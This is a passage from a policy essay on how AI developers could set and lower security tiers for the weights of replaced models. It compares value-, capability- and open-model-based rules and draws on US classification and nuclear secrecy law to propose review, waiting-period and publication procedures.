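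Even on the broad reading, SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply with this requirement by describing modest protection for its retired models and providing it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes a formal downgrade more visible. But a developer whose framework never mentioned retired models would have no change to publish if it reduced their protection.

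Companies' legally enforceable promises may be in different documents from their familiar voluntary policies. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, which covers the protection of model weights, and OpenAI published its own Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. A company that broke a promise in its voluntary policy wouldn't automatically break California law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, noted that developers face financial penalties if they fail to keep the commitments in their legal frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, much less than the cost of serious weight security.

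Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident if it results in death or injury. This is a particular problem for old weights, because a thief might keep them for years, and investigators might never connect a later attack with the theft. Anthropic's proposal would treat the theft itself as an incident, giving the authorities a chance to act before anyone was hurt.

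### A federal order that named two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that named two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required licences for foreign access to them. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

An order that controls a model by name still applies after the developer releases a successor. If Anthropic had launched a better model the day after the order, foreign access to Fable 5 would still have needed a licence. Retiring Fable 5 wouldn't have ended the control either, though customers would have had nothing left to access. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, a closed model could have stopped being covered once a good enough open model appeared, without any official deciding to release it from control.

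Listing controlled models by name avoids having to measure capability or find the right open model for comparison, but officials must keep the list up to date. If they don't add each dangerous successor, an old model could remain under control while a more capable one is not. They also have to decide whether a name covers altered versions, such as a quantised copy or a further-trained one, and remove models that no longer need control, which is easy to neglect once nobody is selling them.

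A licence requirement for foreign access can limit who may use a model abroad without requiring the developer to encrypt its archive or vet the people who can access it.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the models' abilities were the same as they had been on 12 June.

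## How protection tiers could treat a replaced model

A developer can base a replaced model's protection tier on the market value of its weights, the harm they could do, or what attackers can already download. These criteria often lead to the same tier for a new flagship, but they lead to different tiers once the model loses its market value.

### Five rules

| Rule | How it sets the tier | Closest existing example |
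|---|---|---|
| Value rule | The tier follows the model's commercial value | The White House commitments, which treat weights as core intellectual property |
| Capability rule | The tier follows the most dangerous thing the model can do, until the developer deletes or publishes the weights | Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings against a fixed baseline |
| Higher-of rule | The tier is the higher of a value score and a hazard score | Toh and Jain's tiers of access |
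| Open-model rule | Special protection ends when an open-weight model is better overall | The loose reading of the EU exemption |
| Misuse-by-misuse rule | Like the higher-of rule, but with a separate hazard score for each type of misuse, which drops only where an open-weight model is at least as capable | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which compared models separately in biology and computer security |

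The higher-of rule borrows its arithmetic from Toh and Jain, who propose three tiers of access to AI: for learning, for exploration and for full-scale frontier work. They rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier. A company couldn't get easier terms for a dangerous model by calling it educational, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Their tiers decide who may use a model, but a developer could set its security the same way:

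tier = max(value, hazard)

Poor sales then can't lower a tier that the hazard demands.

### One model under all five rules

Suppose a developer scores value and hazard from 1 (very low) to 5 (extreme) and numbers its tiers to match, so that a score of 3 leads to tier 3. Tier 1 is the ordinary security that any company file gets. These tiers are invented for the example and don't correspond to RAND's security levels.

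At launch, the model has a commercial value of 4. Its hazard is 4 in biology and 3 in cyber, and no open-weight model comes close in either. A year later, the developer has replaced the model and its value has fallen to 1. The best open-weight model now scores 3 in biology and 4 in cyber, and is better overall than the replaced model. Later, an open-weight model also reaches 4 in biology.

| Rule | Tier at launch | Tier after replacement | Tier once an open model reaches 4 in biology |
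|---|---|---|---|
| Value rule | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Capability rule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Higher-of rule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Open-model rule | 4 | No special protection | No special protection |
| Misuse-by-misuse rule | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Under the misuse-by-misuse rule, the cyber score drops to 1 after replacement because attackers can download an open-weight model that is better at hacking. The biology score stays at 4 because the open-weight model reaches only 3 in biology. The higher score sets the tier, so the tier is 4 until an open-weight model catches up in biology too, and then it drops to 1.

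### What each rule gets wrong

A rule that sets protection by commercial value fails as soon as the developer replaces the model. The weights would get only the protection given to files of little commercial value, such as old sales reports, even though an attacker who stole them could still get help with a biological weapon that no public model offers.

The open-model rule makes the same mistake for a different reason. *Beyond the Binary* notes that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, after an update in May 2025, beat Claude Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks reported that July. Under this rule, Opus 4 would have lost its special protection about two months after launch, while it was still Anthropic's flagship. But those benchmarks didn't match the risk tests that had led Anthropic to protect the model, so R1's higher score didn't show that it was equally useful to someone building a weapon.

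The capability rule has the opposite problem. By the last column of the table, attackers can get the same help from a free download, yet the developer must keep paying for tier 4 protection until it deletes or publishes the weights. The rule is simple, though, and no other company's careless release can weaken it.

The higher-of rule usually puts a replaced model in the same tier as the capability rule would, because the model's value score has fallen too low to affect the result. The two rules differ mainly for new models that are valuable but harmless, which the developer would guard anyway. The higher-of rule can also hide a gap in the evidence, because nobody has an urgent reason to measure a new model's hazard carefully if it is already in tier 4 for commercial reasons. When the model's value falls, its tier depends on a hazard score that may be little more than a guess.

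The misuse-by-misuse rule fits the example best, but it is the hardest to apply. Someone has to test the old model and competing open models in every dangerous subject. Rounding scores to whole numbers can also hide important differences, since a closed model at 4.4 and an open one at 3.6 would both score 4. The ratchet objection still applies within each subject, because one reckless release could lower the tier of every weaker model. And the drop from 4 to 1 is abrupt for a decision that might be wrong. The rule therefore needs a careful procedure for deciding when a score may fall.

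### How American law treats old secrets

American law already sets a deadline for declassifying most classified records, but it keeps nuclear-weapon data secret until an official decides to declassify it.

*Executive Order 13526* (National Archives, 2009) sets out President Barack Obama's rules for most classified information, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated as the governing rules in December 2025. Records of permanent historical value are declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". An agency can ask to exempt information for any of nine reasons, including that it would help somebody develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction.

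Records exempt from automatic declassification usually open after 50 years at the latest. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, or longer if an appeals panel agrees. The agency must apply to the panel at least a year before the deadline. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that the agency must define the information narrowly and justify the exemption. If the panel doesn't approve the exemption, the records open.

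The Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear secrets, including how nuclear weapons are designed, made and used, in a separate category called Restricted Data. Under the eCFR regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), such information is "never automatically declassified", so an authorised official has to decide to release it. Detailed weapon designs are presumed secret "whether in the active stockpile or retired", since taking a bomb out of service doesn't make its blueprint less useful to someone who wants to build one. The same reasoning supports guarding a dangerous model after its retirement.

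Nuclear secrecy can still end. Officials review their classification guides at least every five years and weigh several factors, including whether the information would help terrorists and whether it is already widely known. Public availability therefore favours release but doesn't decide the matter, whereas under the open-model rule it would. Neither system automatically ends secrecy after a leak, a safeguard the EU code lacks.

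### Deadlines for decisions

Experience with the 25-year deadline suggests that a time limit alone won't keep the number of secrets under control. Automatic declassification began with an order President Bill Clinton signed in 1995. David writes in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that later orders postponed the deadlines and added grounds for exemption, and that relatively few high-level records reached the public.

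But without a deadline, officials may never carry out a review. The Department of Energy's rule *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) argues that a promise to review regulations gives an agency too little incentive to do it. It sets expiry dates for many of the department's regulations, and the nuclear secrecy regulation would expire after five years unless renewed. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless serious objections led the department to withdraw it. Even if the secrecy regulation expired, the nuclear data wouldn't automatically become public, because the Atomic Energy Act would still protect it.

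Developers could set a deadline for reviewing each old model and keep its weights in their current tier until the review is finished. A company that missed the deadline would have to report the delay to its board or regulator. Managers who wanted to save money on security would then have a reason to finish the review.

### Where the comparison with secrecy law fails

The 25-year deadline exists partly so that citizens can learn what their government did. Voters would learn much less from old model weights, and researchers can study the weights without a public release. There is no comparable reason to make weights public just because they are old.

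Officials can also release part of a secret document by blacking out the dangerous passages. A developer can't do this with model weights, because knowledge of dangerous and harmless subjects overlaps throughout the model.

A nuclear design has limited use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. Someone who steals a model that is good at hacking needs only computers to use it. Biology falls somewhere in between, because an attacker needs laboratory skills and materials that are much easier to get than plutonium.

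The timescales also differ. A bomb design can stay sensitive for decades, but an open-weight model may match a closed one within months, so a five-year review would be far too slow for AI.

The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a private company's weights. Nuclear law does let the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, but only if it concerns nuclear weapons, special nuclear material or the use of that material in producing energy.

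Finally, both systems tell officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to. This is a sensible check on governments' tendency to keep too much secret. But a developer in doubt about dangerous weights should protect them, at least for a while, because a theft can't be undone.

### Who should decide on a downgrade

A workable procedure would keep the decision away from people who benefit from a lower tier. The head of a product team may want the storage budget for a new model, and the finance department may consider only the cost. The company's safety researchers could prepare the evidence, and a senior security official with a separate budget could decide. For a model in one of the top two tiers, an outside evaluator should also have to agree.

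Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning their access tiers. Developers can assign the tiers themselves, which is fast but leaves nobody to check their work. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which carry more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies each tier against published criteria. The same body could check downgrades.

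The US government may already be building some of this capacity. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), President Trump issued an executive order in June asking developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. He also directed national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks. The order covers new models, but evaluators who had tested a model at launch would be well placed to test it again later.

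Raising a model's protection tier should be easier than lowering it. Nuclear classification already works this way. A person trained to classify documents can raise a document's level if it repeats information marked as secret in another document, but needs an approved classification guide to lower the level. In an AI company, any senior member of the security team might be able to raise a model's tier immediately, while a downgrade would need the full procedure.

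### What evidence a downgrade needs

The developer would first test the old model after malicious fine-tuning, using the best current tools, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Unlike OpenAI, it would then fine-tune and test the best open-weight model in the same way. In a downgrade review, testing the old model less thoroughly than the open-weight model would be more harmful than the reverse, because the developer could then end protection too soon.

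A small test can't show that two models are equally capable. Suppose the open model solves 62 of 100 biology tasks and the old closed model solves 60. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.069

That is 6.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points in the closed model's favour to about 16 points in the open model's, and the closed model could easily be the more dangerous one.

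Medical researchers who want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than an existing one decide in advance how large a difference they can accept, then run a trial big enough to rule out anything larger. A developer could similarly require evidence that the open model is no more than 5 points worse. If both models solve about 60% of the tasks, the developer would need roughly 740 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task could reduce that number.

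Test scores aren't enough on their own, so the developer should also check that attackers can afford to run the open-weight model and that the old weights don't reveal ways to attack the current flagship.

A developer should also consider its old models in combination, since their small hazards can add up. The executive order lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts don't. A developer could likewise test its old models as a group before lowering the protection of any of them.

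### Events that should trigger a review

A fixed schedule would miss sudden changes, so certain events should start a review immediately. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after a material change in its training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. Archived weights don't change, so only changes in tools and release method apply to them. Events outside the company can also justify a review.

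| Event | What it could change | Likely direction of the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a stronger open-weight model | Attackers may no longer need the old weights | Down |
| Defences improve and most targets adopt them | The same help may do less harm | Down |
| Researchers find a better way to train or equip old models | The weights may become more useful to attackers | Up |
| Users or researchers discover a dangerous ability | The launch tests may have missed something | Up |
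| Attacks developed on the old model work on the flagship | A theft could endanger current customers | Up |
| The developer retires the model, moves the archive or sells the company | The number of copies and the people in charge may change | None, but storage needs a new check |
| A year passes without a review | The evidence may be out of date | Either |

A developer may need to raise a model's tier again even after a careful downgrade. Suppose the invented model has dropped to tier 1, and a new training method then raises its biology score from 4 to 5 but leaves the open-weight model at 4. The old model again has a capability that attackers can't get by downloading the open-weight model, so it should move to tier 5.

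Nuclear law has a precedent for returning a replaced model to a stricter tier after its protection has been lowered. Under the US Code (2019), officials can return information to the Restricted Data category after moving it to a less strict one.

A company should keep a tier 1 model in its registry of copies and not let employees freely copy it to their own machines, so that it can still upgrade the model's protection later. Both measures take little money or effort.

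### A waiting period

After approving a downgrade, the developer should keep all the model's existing controls for a waiting period. Six months would give outside evaluators time to repeat the tests, and attackers' tools might improve during that time in ways that change the result.

The delay can be worth its cost even if it rarely changes the decision. Suppose a downgrade would save $1 million a year, so a six-month wait costs $500,000. Suppose the wait exposes a serious mistake in 5% of cases, and each mistake would have raised the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points. If a theft would do $1 billion of harm, catching a mistake prevents $20 million of expected harm a year. On average, waiting then prevents $1 million of harm, twice its cost, even if the developer would have found every mistake by itself a year later.

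A tier 4 model could also move down one tier at a time, with a short check after each step, rather than dropping abruptly as it would under the misuse-by-misuse rule. The developer should tell its regulator or outside evaluator about the plan in advance. Thieves could use a detailed public notice to time an attack, so the developer could publish its reasons without naming the storage site, the controls or the date of the change.

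### Lower security is not permission to publish

A developer that lowers a model's tier still has the only authorised copies. If lowering the tier was a mistake, the developer can restore the old controls, and the mistake does no harm unless someone stole the weights in the meantime. Publishing the weights lets anyone keep a copy permanently, so it needs a separate decision and stronger evidence.

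The executive order makes a similar distinction. Officials may change the classification of a secret document that hasn't left the government. Once they have properly released it, they can reclassify it only under strict conditions, including that they can reasonably recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. Model weights on the internet would fail that condition almost immediately.

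Tse and colleagues propose three zones for decisions about publishing weights. A green model is safe enough to publish even if somebody removes its safeguards. A yellow model should have a restricted or gradual release, and a red model's release should be suspended. They argue that the threshold for dangerous capability should be lower for an open release than for a closed service, because the developer loses its other controls.

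The framework's example of gradual release is the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it under controlled conditions, then more people got access, including through a programming interface. Its developer, Z.AI, published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI also helped write the framework, so the example comes from an interested party.

Customers may have used a replaced flagship model for a year or more. Their experience can reveal unexpected abilities, but it isn't a substitute for testing what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

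*Beyond the Binary* suggests verified access instead of full publication for models that are risky but scientifically useful. Only researchers with suitable credentials could download the weights. The paper compares this to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to sensitive data and require them to keep it secure. But leaked weights could help someone carry out a cyberattack, unlike a leaked medical database. The paper also suggests a sandbox that gives researchers no copy of the weights, which would be safer for the most dangerous old models.

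These proposals don't directly address models that a developer has replaced, and some of their wording could leave such models with too little protection. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for releases "well below the frontier". A closed flagship will eventually fit that description as newer models overtake it, even if it is still unusually good at biology. Toh and Jain's top tier is for models "at or near the frontier", which raises the same problem. They also advise that tests of dangerous capabilities should mainly determine the boundary between the upper two tiers, which would mostly solve the problem, provided the threshold didn't rise with each new flagship.

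When deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer could combine the misuse-by-misuse comparison with a fixed limit. It might publish only if open-weight models match the model in every dangerous subject and none of the model's own hazard scores is above 2. The fixed limit would prevent a series of small steps from justifying the release of ever more dangerous models. The invented model would fail this test even in the last column of the table, because its biology hazard is still 4.

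### Would the top tiers fill up?

A tier loses its purpose if it contains everything, just as officials can become careless with secrets when too many documents are secret.

The size of a tier depends on how quickly models enter it and how long they stay. In a steady state:

number of models = models added per year × average years in the tier

Suppose a company adds four models a year to tier 4. Under the capability rule, if it never deletes or publishes any, it will have 40 models in the tier after a decade. If reviews let the average model leave the tier after three years, the number settles at about 12. The buildup under the capability rule is a strong argument against protecting every model forever, and the misuse-by-misuse rule would largely prevent this buildup.

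Biology could still cause a backlog of models that need protection, because models may stay dangerous in that field for longer. But 40 models in one offline archive can share the same guards. Testing them all is a greater burden, which the company could reduce by grouping similar models. If an open-weight model matches the most dangerous member of a group in every type of misuse, the weaker members probably don't need separate full reviews. The company could run a quick test to find exceptions.

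A tier can also fill up with models rated as a precaution. A developer that can't rule out a danger may reasonably start with strong protection, but it should set a date for better tests, because a provisional rating can easily become permanent without one. Toh and Jain similarly suggest that models not yet shown to be safe go provisionally into the next higher tier until the developer supplies the evidence.

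### Can small developers afford it?

A company with 20 employees can't run the same security programme as Google. Applying strict rules to every old model could drive small developers out of business and leave a few large companies in control of AI.

Most small developers would never need the upper tiers, because their models are far behind the best open ones in every dangerous subject. A short screening test could confirm this. But size alone isn't a safe basis for an exemption, because a small company could build a specialised model for designing viruses more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. Toh and Jain would put such a model in a higher tier than a general one of equal capability.

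Small developers could share the cost of testing. Every developer needs to know how dangerous the best open-weight models are, so a public institute could test those models once and give the results to all of them. If each round of tests cost $500,000 and 50 companies split the cost, each would pay $10,000. Each developer would still have to pay to test its own model.

Companies could also share an archive for their replaced models. Suppose ten companies each guard one dangerous model, and each faces a 1% chance of theft a year. On average, thieves would steal one model every ten years. If the companies jointly paid for an archive with a 0.1% yearly chance of a break-in, the average would fall to one model every 100 years, even if a thief who got in took all ten. The archive would need to keep each company's weights under a separate key, to limit the damage from a break-in and to stop competitors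 from looking at each other's models.

These figures are only illustrations. *Beyond the Binary* says that restricted access requires continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, but it doesn't estimate the cost, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate for a small developer. Governments may have to subsidise the archive if they want small companies to work on models with dangerous abilities. A company that still couldn't afford to protect such a model would have to delete every copy when it stopped selling it.
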